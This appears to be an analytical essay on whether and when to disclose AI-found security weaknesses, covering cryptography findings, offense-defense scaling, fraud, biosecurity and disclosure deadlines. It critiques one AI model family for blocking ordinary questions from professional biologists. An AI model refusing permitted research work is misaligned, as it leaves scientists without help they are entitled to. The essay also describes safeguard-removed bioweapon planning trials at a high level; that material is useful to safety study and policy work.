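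They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research which people could misuse will increase the harm from misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so the wider benefits of open science might still justify some of those publications. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Openness has favoured defenders in ordinary software, but a model's weaknesses take a lot of work to study and are rarely simple to fix. The developer also can't make users install an improved version, and users who want the dangerous behaviour have a good reason not to.

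These doubts apply more to a model that finds software flaws than to the flaws it finds. A patch can remove each flaw, but a complete defence against the model would require fixing every flaw it could find in all the world's software. A developer can therefore be right to publish a finding while holding back the model that made it.

The argument for publishing software flaws has weakened since 2020. It relied partly on attackers needing time to turn a published fix into an attack, and Mythos Preview has done that in under an hour.

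### Marginal risk, and what to compare a release with

The premise that attackers would get the knowledge anyway is about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what attackers could already do, or could soon do, without it. Measuring marginal risk requires comparing the release with an alternative scenario, and the conclusion can depend on which alternative is chosen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a capability causes 10 units of harm a month until defenders adapt. A careless rival expects to release a model with this capability in six months, without warning anyone. Defenders would then need 24 months to adapt, and the total harm would be 240 units. If a careful developer released an equally capable model first and helped maintainers prepare, defenders would need only 15 months and the total harm would be 150 units, with the rival's later release adding none.

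The careful release adds 150 units of harm if no one would otherwise have the capability, but it prevents a net 90 if the rival would otherwise release it in six months and cause 240. If the rival would release it only with probability *p*, going first lowers the expected harm when 240*p* is greater than 150, or when *p* is above 62.5%. If the rival would be just as careful, going first only brings the same 150 units of harm six months sooner.

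Developers are tempted to overestimate *p*. Shevlane and Dafoe say that a researcher should ignore what others are expected to publish and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If three laboratories hold the same dangerous result and each assumes that another will publish it, all three may publish something that each would have preferred to keep secret.

This is good advice among researchers who might follow a common rule, since each publishes partly because they expect the others to. It is less convincing when a competitor has already set a release date and will keep to it whatever others do. A developer who ignores that competitor will misjudge the effect of its own release. A better question is whether the rival would also hold back if this developer did. If so, the rival's planned release doesn't justify the developer's own. Knowledge that attackers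 would discover for themselves should be taken into account in either case, because no agreement among researchers can prevent that discovery.

### A break-even rule

The rule below shows how many attacks the fixes must stop to make up for the extra attackers. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data.

The harm from a kind of attack is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage each success does. Suppose a release multiplies the number of attempts by (1 + *a*), because more people now know how to attack. Suppose also that the fixes it prompts reduce the success rate per attempt by a share *f*. A baseline harm of *H* then becomes

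*H* × (1 + *a*) × (1 − *f*).

This is less than *H* if 1 − *f* is less than 1/(1 + *a*), or in other words if

*f* > *a*/(1 + *a*).

If attempts rise by 30% (*a* = 0.3), the fixes must stop more than 23% of the attacks that would have succeeded for harm to fall. From a baseline harm of 100, harm falls to 100 × 1.3 × 0.6 = 78 if the fixes stop 40% of those attacks (*f* = 0.4), but rises to 100 × 1.3 × 0.8 = 104 if they stop only 20% (*f* = 0.2).

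| Increase in attempted attacks | Share of successes the fixes must prevent |
|---|---|
| 10% (*a* = 0.1) | 9% |
| 30% (*a* = 0.3) | 23% |
| 100% (*a* = 1) | 50% |
| 900% (*a* = 9) | 90% |

The required share never reaches 100%, however many new attackers there are. A fix that removes a weakness completely is therefore worth far more than one that only makes attacks harder, because it works against any number of attempts. To measure marginal risk, *a* and *f* should include only what the release changes. If attackers were about to learn the secret anyway, *a* is small, and if maintainers were about to repair the flaw anyway, *f* is small.

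The rule leaves out delay. Attackers can start on the day of the release, while fixes take time to write and install. Suppose the baseline harm is 100 a month, *a* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.4. Harm is then 130 a month until the fixes take effect and 78 a month afterwards. If the fixes take longer than about five months, the release increases total harm over the first year, even though it satisfies the rule. Telling maintainers before telling the public shortens the dangerous period.

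It also leaves out rare catastrophes. Suppose a release reduces everyday harm from 100 to 78 but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does 30,000 in harm. That chance adds 30 to the expected harm, for a total of 108, so the release now looks like a mistake. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance from a few years of experience, and for the most dangerous capabilities the decision may depend almost entirely on a guess about it.

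Finally, an average can hide uneven protection. A value of 0.4 for *f* might mean that half of all machines get a fix that stops 80% of attacks and the other half get nothing. If attackers choose targets at random, the total harm still falls to 78, but the harm to the unprotected half rises from 50 to 65. If attackers can tell which machines lack the fix and attack only those, the total rises to 130, the same as it would be without the fix.

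### HAWK and the old RSA keys

In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. Fixing a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics can take far more work than patching a programming mistake, because everyone who relies on the algorithm may have to change to a different one or to longer keys. But a weakness may be of no practical use to anybody. The security expert Schneier (2026) points out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that even a result that astonishes cryptographers can fall far short of breaking real traffic, because they design algorithms with future breakthroughs in mind.

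Deciding whether to reveal the weakness in HAWK was easy. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's schemes if they were powerful enough. The US standards institute, NIST, was considering it as a future standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the weakness in 60 hours for about $100,000, after two years of expert review had missed it. The weakness halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the estimated work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, though larger versions remained impractical to attack.

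Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its finding in June and published the results on 28 July, with code to demonstrate them. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. The withdrawal came the day after publication. Nobody was using HAWK, so the results gave attackers no systems to attack, and the fix was not to adopt it. If NIST had already made HAWK a standard, the same discovery would have been far harder to handle.

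The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said that the world is now replacing its old public-key algorithms with new ones, and that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at testing them.

The attack on HAWK was also easy to check. Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that if an attack runs in a few hours, its finders can share the code and anyone can confirm that it works. Subtler results need experts to check them. On the same day, Anthropic published an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, with no effect on the full version. The model had found it in a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct. Until somebody has checked a claim, it can frighten people, but defenders can't act sensibly on it.

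Google DeepMind's findings, announced in November, were a less clear-cut case. RSA is a much older public-key algorithm whose strength depends on key length. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the cost of attacking 1024-bit keys. Disclosure could harm anyone who still relies on these legacy keys, a risk that didn't exist with HAWK. But a fix was already available, because keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

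The announcement therefore gave people another reason to use the solution they already had. How much good it does depends on who still has the old keys. They are probably people with equipment that is hard to update, or organisations where nobody is paying attention, and neither group will respond quickly to a warning. If the cheaper attacks are still expensive in absolute terms, the attackers who gain most will be those with money but without the skill to find the shortcuts themselves. On balance, the risk to users seems small but real.

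### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept secret

Anthropic's July report ended with the question of what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that had an immediate effect on the real world. Something close to that happened within months. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government, but they named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the new algorithms that should withstand quantum computers.

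The discovery, which concerned algorithms in current use, has some outside confirmation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

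The companies had a good reason to withhold the methods, because defenders don't need them. Publication can help defenders by giving them an idea they lack or by warning them to act, and here a warning was enough. Replacement algorithms already existed, and they rest on different mathematics, so a bank can install them without knowing how the old ones fail. Under the break-even rule, a warning without the method produces much of the benefit, *f*, while adding much less to the number of attacks, *a*. The choice would be harder if no replacement existed, because other researchers might need the details to invent one.

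But the secret has to last until people have switched. On 2 December, the NSA had called for the country's most sensitive systems to move to the new algorithms immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are richer and better informed than almost anyone else who has to switch, brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Two laboratories had separately found weaknesses in a short time, which suggests that a third could too, although the companies have not said whether they found the same ones. If Chinese models are less than a year behind, as Amodei thinks, somebody else may well make the discovery before most of the world has switched.

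Once people know that a weakness exists, they have more reason to look for it, and advice about which algorithms to abandon can narrow the search, much as a software patch shows where the flaw was. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the problem probably lay in elliptic-curve cryptography, which much of the web uses. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) recounts that the New York Times identified the same field as an area of concern on 7 December. The companies have not confirmed that the problem lies there. If the outsiders are right, withholding the field's name kept it secret for less than a week, but the method may stay secret for much longer if it is withheld.

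### Objections to the secrecy

Soghoian mainly complains that the public got a warning without enough information to act on it sensibly. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms and apparently didn't address the private findings. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the government's advice. Organisations that panic may rush a change that needs planning and testing, and rushing costs more and can take important systems offline. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) likewise found that the lack of detail had allowed increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

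In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) defends waiting patiently for disclosure, as she thinks everyone should have done with a different set of findings by Anthropic. These concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum algorithms. Anthropic shared them privately with several cryptographers in November. A new group of experts then put up a website promising a statement, and people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe. By 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a claim that 2048-bit RSA had been broken, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*. Anthropic published the findings that day, and the experts concluded that they provided no practical way to break any standard in use.

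People can wait patiently for a disclosure that is a few days away, but those worried about the December weaknesses have no date to wait for, and no independent expert can publish an assessment of them. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST speaking for the government instead of the NSA. This seems a sensible compromise if the experts describe only which algorithms are affected and how badly. Attackers would learn something from an algorithm's name, but they can already read the public guesses, and people who run unaffected systems would learn that they don't need to rush.

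Telling only one government has another drawback. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. If the NSA didn't know, it now has knowledge that could help it read other countries' messages, while most of those countries have only a warning. This may make Americans safer, but it is awkward for an agency that also breaks codes to hold a global public good.

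The argument soon spread from whether to publish discoveries to whether to make them. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at their findings, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work. The agency says it wants to protect the laboratories from foreign spies and denies trying to slow technological progress. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts insist controls on research would damage national security. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that such controls could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

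Shafi Goldwasser supports caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but not slowing the research that produces them (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Rivals can make the same discoveries, so a country that stops looking loses its advance warning without hindering them. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

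Anthropic's new rules nevertheless prohibit customers from using its models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The safeguards apply even to customers the company has already vetted for security work. Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models but admits that they may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that they will hinder the engineers who must identify vulnerable systems and build secure replacements.

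His worry is most serious for the replacement algorithms. Schneier notes that lattice-based algorithms have been studied for less time than RSA, which makes them an easier target for mathematical research. The December warning is speeding up the move to them. If they have a serious weakness, it would be much better for a friendly researcher to find it before the move is complete, as happened with HAWK.

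## Whether stronger AI favours attack or defence

How much a release helps each side depends partly on how capable AI already is. A tool that finds a tenth of a program's flaws leaves attackers and defenders in a very different position from one that finds nearly all of them. The attack-defence balance, which most of the literature calls the "offense-defense balance", is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides grow stronger.

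The balance between attack and defence can change with the amount spent, though earlier writers often described it as a fixed ratio. Under a fixed ratio, if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, then $6 million should overcome a defence that cost $2 million. But a wall along half a border does little good, because an army can march round it. Spending twice as much to wall the whole border makes the defence far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its invasion to take advantage of the gap.

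### When both sides find more flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. In their model, a system has a fixed number of flaws, *N*. Attackers find *A* of them at random and defenders find *D*. A flaw is a zero-day if attackers have found it and defenders haven't, so the expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender are equally likely to find any one of them. The table shows what happens as both get better tools.

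| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Flaws that attackers find | Zero-days (flaws that attackers find and defenders miss) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 30% | 30 | 21 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 70% | 70 | 21 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |

At first, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so better tools mostly give attackers more zero-days. Once each side can find more than 50% of the flaws, further improvement leaves attackers with fewer that defenders haven't also found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

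They expect it wherever four conditions hold. A full defence at any one point must stop attacks there, and defenders must eventually be able to cover every point. Before then, attackers must be able to find gaps. Finally, the attack as a whole must succeed if and only if it gets through at one or more points.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, one missile in 25 gets through, so 4 get through in an attack of 100 and 40 in an attack of 1,000, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. More investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the ship can't fill all the space around it with interceptors.

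In software, stronger AI starts to favour defence sooner if both sides find the same flaws, as they might if they use similar AI systems. When each side finds half the flaws, a correlation of 0.6 between their discoveries cuts the number of zero-days from 25 to 10. Human researchers' discoveries seem to have overlapped much less. Garfinkel and Dafoe recount Eric Rescorla's 2005 argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so finding more of them does little to reduce what attackers can exploit. The model gives the same result when each side finds only a small share of the flaws.

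An attacker may need only one zero-day, though, and the last few are hard to eliminate. If each side finds 99% of the flaws, attackers have a 63% chance of finding at least one that defenders missed. That chance falls to about 10% if each side finds 99.9%.

New code can also undo the defenders' progress. If the program grows until it has 200 flaws and each side still finds only 90, the number of zero-days rises from 9 to about 50. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to give defenders more products, and more complex ones, to protect. Lohn also thinks AI may help people design software with fewer flaws.

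The most important omission is probably installation. In the model, a flaw is harmless once defenders know about it, but a real machine stays vulnerable until it has the patch. Let *p* be each side's chance of finding a flaw and *q* the chance that a machine has installed any given fix. The number of flaws that attackers know and the machine still has is then

100 × *p* × (1 − *qp*).

If *q* is 90%, this number peaks at about 28 and falls to 10 when both sides find everything. If *q* is 50% or less, it never falls, and each improvement in the tools helps attackers more than defenders. If the 26% of flaws fully fixed in Verizon's study is typical, many organisations are far below 50%. The formula also slightly overstates how well defenders do, because it leaves out what attackers learn from patches.

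Nobody knows how many flaws the world's software contains, so we can't tell where it is on this curve. Comparing independent searches would help estimate the number. If two teams each find 50 flaws in a program and 25 of them are the same, the program probably has about 100. But if both teams use the same AI model, they will find more of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

### How long the leaders stay ahead

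Attackers and defenders don't usually get equally good tools at the same time. A few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and everyone else gets similar abilities later. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why followers eventually reach any given capability but don't necessarily catch up with the leaders.

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs have an "access effect" (more people can afford the same performance) and, at the same time, a "performance effect" (the same money buys more performance).

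Pilz and colleagues cite figures in which AI chips delivered twice as much computing per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a capability that costs the leader $100 million to reach costs $10 million after 1.8 years and $1 million after 3.6 years. But by the time somebody with $10 million reaches it, the leader's $100 million buys what would once have cost $1 billion, so the leader is as far ahead as before.

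Leading developers have also raised their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. But anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads them once the developer publishes them, doesn't have to wait.

The lead can protect people if defenders use it to get past the dangerous middle of the curve. Suppose attackers have a tool that finds half of the 100 flaws. If defenders also find half, attackers are left with 25 zero-days, but if defenders have a better model that finds 90%, attackers are left with 5. If attackers get the better model and defenders have the weaker one, attackers have 45. The outcome depends heavily on who gets the best model first and whether defenders finish the repairs before attackers catch up.

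A richer company loses this advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains little, and others can catch up. The leader can still run more copies of its model, but it can't count on having a better one. The outcome then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence when everyone has it. In software, a ceiling could help defenders, because a model that finds every flaw leaves attackers with no zero-days, provided that people install the fixes.

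In a domain that favours attack, a better model may not help defenders enough, even before performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein predictor that still can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker predictor. In biology, the leading developers may not even be the first to reach a capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did, so a small group could build a similar specialised tool.

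### Why AI has no single balance

According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the balance between attack and defence depends on the attacker's objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah add that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another (*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A general-purpose model can fix flaws in a browser, impersonate a chief executive and advise on virology, and there is no reason to expect the same side to gain from all three.

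Asking the same four questions about each domain is more useful than averaging the results into one verdict on AI as a whole. That verdict would have to weigh thousands of frauds and break-ins, which people can count, against the small chance of an engineered pandemic, which they can only guess. Anyone who thinks that chance is relatively high will conclude that AI favours attack, even if it favours defence in software.

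| | Software flaws | Fraud and impersonation | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders remove the weakness? | Yes, one flaw at a time | No, but they can check identities in other ways | Rarely, though they can make infection less likely |
| How fast does a fix spread? | Hours to years, depending on who runs the machine | As fast as organisations and people change their habits | Months or years for a new vaccine or drug |
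| Who pays? | Maintainers, vendors and whoever installs the fix | Banks, telephone companies and victims | Mostly governments, with few ordinary customers |
| How bad is one failure? | Usually limited, sometimes very costly | Usually one person or company | Possibly a pandemic |

### Software

Experts have not agreed on whether AI currently helps attackers or defenders more. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues found more evidence than a year earlier that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, but they judged the balance between attack and defence hard to predict. An October 2025 update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, called the balance "currently unclear" and gave an argument for each side. Attackers need only one critical flaw, while defenders have to find and fix them all. But an attacker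 usually has to take several steps after getting in, and defenders can catch them at any step. If an attack takes five steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each, about a third of attacks go unnoticed. If better monitoring raises the chance to 40%, about 8% do.

The same update cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly make attacks more effective and efficient by 2027. AI can improve defence as well, so the forecast doesn't settle which side will benefit more, but it does mean that defenders who don't improve will be in danger.

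More recent measurements cover only parts of the balance between attack and defence, and most favour attackers. By October 2025, the time to fix a flaw after its disclosure had shrunk to days in some cases. Mythos Preview has since turned fixes into exploits far faster than most organisations install the fixes, and the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. But these measurements don't include attacks that were prevented because a maintainer found the flaw first. Anthropic's repairs to browsers and operating systems may have prevented many such attacks, but nobody can count them directly.

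*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. More vulnerabilities exist than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so attackers choose the targets that are most likely to pay. A small clinic with old software may have been safe mainly because attacking it wasn't worth the time. If AI does most of the work of an attack cheaply, the clinic could lose this protection even if its software gets no worse.

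The largest technology companies, by contrast, have the money to invest in AI defences, and they have a motive because states attack them often and a successful break-in can affect millions or billions of their users. Some have already begun. Stronger AI may therefore make well-maintained software safer while making neglected software more dangerous.

### Fraud and impersonation

Software patches can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and Corsi and colleagues think attackers have a natural advantage in this kind of deception. One person can make a convincing fake with readily available tools, while a defence has to work across many platforms and keep adapting to new tricks. People with little technical knowledge or a poor internet connection may be unable to use AI to protect themselves.

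Software that detects cloned voices can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when cloned calls are rare. If it listens to a million calls, of which 100 use a cloned voice, and it catches 95 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls, it raises more than 100 false alarms for every correct one. Better fakes make the problem worse, and a perfect imitation would leave the software nothing to detect, so the attacker gains the advantage as voice cloning approaches perfection.

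Other defences work even if nobody spots the fake. An employee who gets an urgent call from the chief executive can hang up and ring back on a number the company already has. This stops even a perfect voice clone, because the attacker would also have to take over the telephone line. Banks can delay unusual transfers and use AI to look for suspicious payment patterns, which a flawless voice doesn't hide.

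These checks take time, and the people who could add them don't always bear the losses. A bank that has to refund its customers has good reason to pay for better checks. If customers bear the loss, the bank may prefer faster payments. But most failures are small enough for the victims to recover and for others to learn from them, so society can adjust by trial and error, which it can't do with a pandemic.

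### Biology

Bengio and colleagues think biosecurity may favour attackers, mainly because defenders can't patch the human body. A vaccine or drug usually works against one pathogen or a few related ones, and defenders have to design, test, manufacture and deliver each one. OpenAI's action plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that useful progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinical systems. AI can considerably speed up the design of a vaccine or drug, but it can't make a patient's immune system respond sooner.

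The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has a "100 Days Mission", which aims to cut vaccine development to 100 days. Even then, if infections doubled every week and nothing slowed them, they would multiply about 20,000-fold before the vaccine was ready.

Attackers face physical obstacles too. They have to obtain or make a pathogen, keep it alive and spread it. Good advice replaces only some of the skill this takes. How much AI helps is hard to measure safely. Anthropic ran controlled trials in which people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Such trials test only planning, which is the beginning of an attack. Several companies nevertheless added safeguards to their new models in 2025, because they couldn't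 rule out from their tests that the models would meaningfully help novices.

There is some evidence that people want AI's help to develop biological weapons. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases, from a report Anthropic released in September 2026, of researchers using Claude for work that could have helped develop such weapons. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Much of biology is dual-use, so these cases don't show that anyone was close to having a weapon.

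Attacks with engineered diseases would probably be rare, which makes it hard to learn whether a defence works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year and a new defence cuts it to 0.1%. The chance of going ten years with no attack is about 90% without the defence and 99% with it, so a government that sees no attack in that time learns almost nothing about whether the defence was worth the money. A software company can see within months whether its customers suffer fewer break-ins, but a government that cuts spending on biodefence may see no difference for decades, and then suffer a catastrophic attack that the spending might have prevented.

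Defenders against biological attacks have a better chance if they guard the few steps that most attacks must go through than if they try to prepare a cure for every possible pathogen. Preparing every cure would be like missile defence, where defenders can never cover every point. Many attackers would need to order DNA from a manufacturer, for example, and the manufacturer can check the order. The simplest check compares the order with the DNA of known pathogens. AI could help an attacker design a sequence that looks unfamiliar but does the same harm, so screeners also need to work out what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

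Screening DNA orders is a weakest-link good, because an attacker can look for the one company that doesn't check. Careful companies bear the cost and may lose customers to careless ones, so governments have a good reason to require screening from every company. Screening also doesn't protect against a natural epidemic or someone who can make DNA in their own laboratory.

Detecting an outbreak early helps whatever its source. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for something new, without deciding beforehand which disease to look for. If infections double every week, noticing an outbreak three weeks earlier means doctors face one-eighth as many cases. Cleaner indoor air and better masks also work against many diseases, including ones nobody has seen. They are biology's closest equivalent to a software patch that removes a whole class of flaws, but somebody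 has to pay for them in every building.

No single measure has to be perfect. If screening, detection and protective equipment each independently halve the expected harm, an eighth of it remains. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) organises American biodefence in layers of this kind, from prevention and detection to response and recovery. It includes attribution (working out who is responsible for an attack), partly because this can deter the next attacker.

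Developers began to offer tools for this work in 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery. In May, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered it to vetted defenders. The *Rosalind Biodefense Program* gives them free use of the model for work such as monitoring outbreaks, modelling their spread and developing treatments. The program is open to qualified applicants worldwide. OpenAI can narrow or revoke access, and its action plan excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. Since September, eligible organisations worldwide have also been able to use GPT-Rosalind for other life-science research.

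One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders, including novel designs, by what the sequence would do. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model can help identify promising treatments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen mutant enzymes, and CEPI has access for its work on vaccines. These plans and partnerships show that defenders want the tools, but they don't yet show how much safer the tools will make anyone.

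Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its Fable models block many of the questions that professional biologists ask. *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, describes a separate access programme for the company's more capable Mythos-class models. Anthropic is setting up the programme with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. In the same announcement, Anthropic also offers 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists in general, but these don't exempt vaccine researchers from the filters.

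A blanket refusal is especially harmful in biology, because a researcher developing a treatment may have to ask the same questions as an attacker, such as how a virus infects cells. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, proposes matching access to each tool's risk and verifying that users have a legitimate purpose. The developer could then also oversee what users do with the tool.

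Vetted access will probably help most with screening and detection. A leading developer's model may recognise a dangerous sequence that somebody designed with a weaker one, and a screening company can use an improved check on its next order. For vaccines and drugs, the model helps with only part of the work. If GPT-Rosalind finds a promising candidate in a day, the candidate must still pass laboratory tests and clinical trials and be manufactured before it protects anybody.

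## Giving defenders access first, and for how long

A developer that gives defenders early access to a model has to decide how long to wait before releasing it more widely. Releasing it too soon gives attackers the model while maintainers are still writing patches, but waiting too long deprives everyone outside the programme, including most defenders, of a useful tool, and somebody else may release an equivalent anyway. People who report software flaws have argued about a similar choice since the 1990s, when some of them lost patience with slow vendors and began posting flaws to public mailing lists before any patch existed.

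### Why flaw reports have deadlines

Publishing a flaw immediately puts pressure on the vendor, but it also tells attackers about the flaw before anyone can fix it. Keeping it secret until the vendor is ready avoids this, but a fast patch costs the vendor more than a slow one, so the vendor may delay. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a coordinator that sets a deadline and a vendor that decides when to patch. In their model, the best policy is for the coordinator to keep the flaw secret for a while but threaten to publish it sooner than the vendor would like.

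As a hypothetical example, suppose a vendor can patch a flaw in 30 days if it hurries, but uses whatever time it gets and takes 300 days without a deadline. Each day that attackers know about the flaw and no patch exists causes one unit of harm. While the flaw is secret, there is a small chance each day that an attacker finds it independently.

| Policy | Expected harm if the daily chance is 0.2% | Expected harm if the daily chance is 2% |
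|---|---|---|
| Publish at once, patch on day 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Secrecy with a 30-day deadline | 1 | 7 |
| Secrecy with a 90-day deadline | 8 | 48 |
| Secrecy with no deadline, patch on day 300 | 74 | 250 |

When attackers rarely find the flaw themselves, either deadline is far better than immediate publication or open-ended secrecy. The 30-day deadline looks best only because the table leaves out the risk that rushing produces a bad patch.

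Real flaws differ too much for one deadline to suit them all. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* describes a later model in which the right deadline depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software. If several vendors share a flaw, no deadline guarantees that all of them will patch it.

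Ninety days became the normal deadline for patching a flaw before its details are published, largely through Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A flaw that the vendor patches on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes the details on day 90, although a vendor that has nearly finished can ask for up to 14 more days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

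The deadlines seem to work. Google (2015) reported that vendors had met the deadline for 85% of the 154 Project Zero flaws they had fixed by then, and for 95% of the more recent ones. Both figures exclude unfixed flaws. Google Project Zero (2019) later found that one vendor was responding 40% faster, though there is no way to tell how much of that was due to the deadline.

In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it also announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) announced the trial and said that Google's AI flaw finder, Big Sleep, would follow the same rule. Outsiders can then see that a vendor has a flaw to fix without learning what the flaw is.

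### Rescorla's doubts

All of this assumes that reporting a flaw is better than saying nothing. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned that. Once a vendor releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw, and many machines stay vulnerable for months. Call the harm from these public attacks *C*ₚᵤᵦ. If the finder keeps quiet, perhaps nobody will ever find the flaw again, and it will do no harm at all. But with probability *p* an attacker finds it and exploits it privately for a while, which does additional harm *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ before the flaw comes to light and the public attacks begin. Reporting the flaw lowers the expected harm only if

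*p* × (*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ.

*p* must be above 80% if the private attacks would do a quarter as much harm as the public ones, and above 50% even if they would do just as much.

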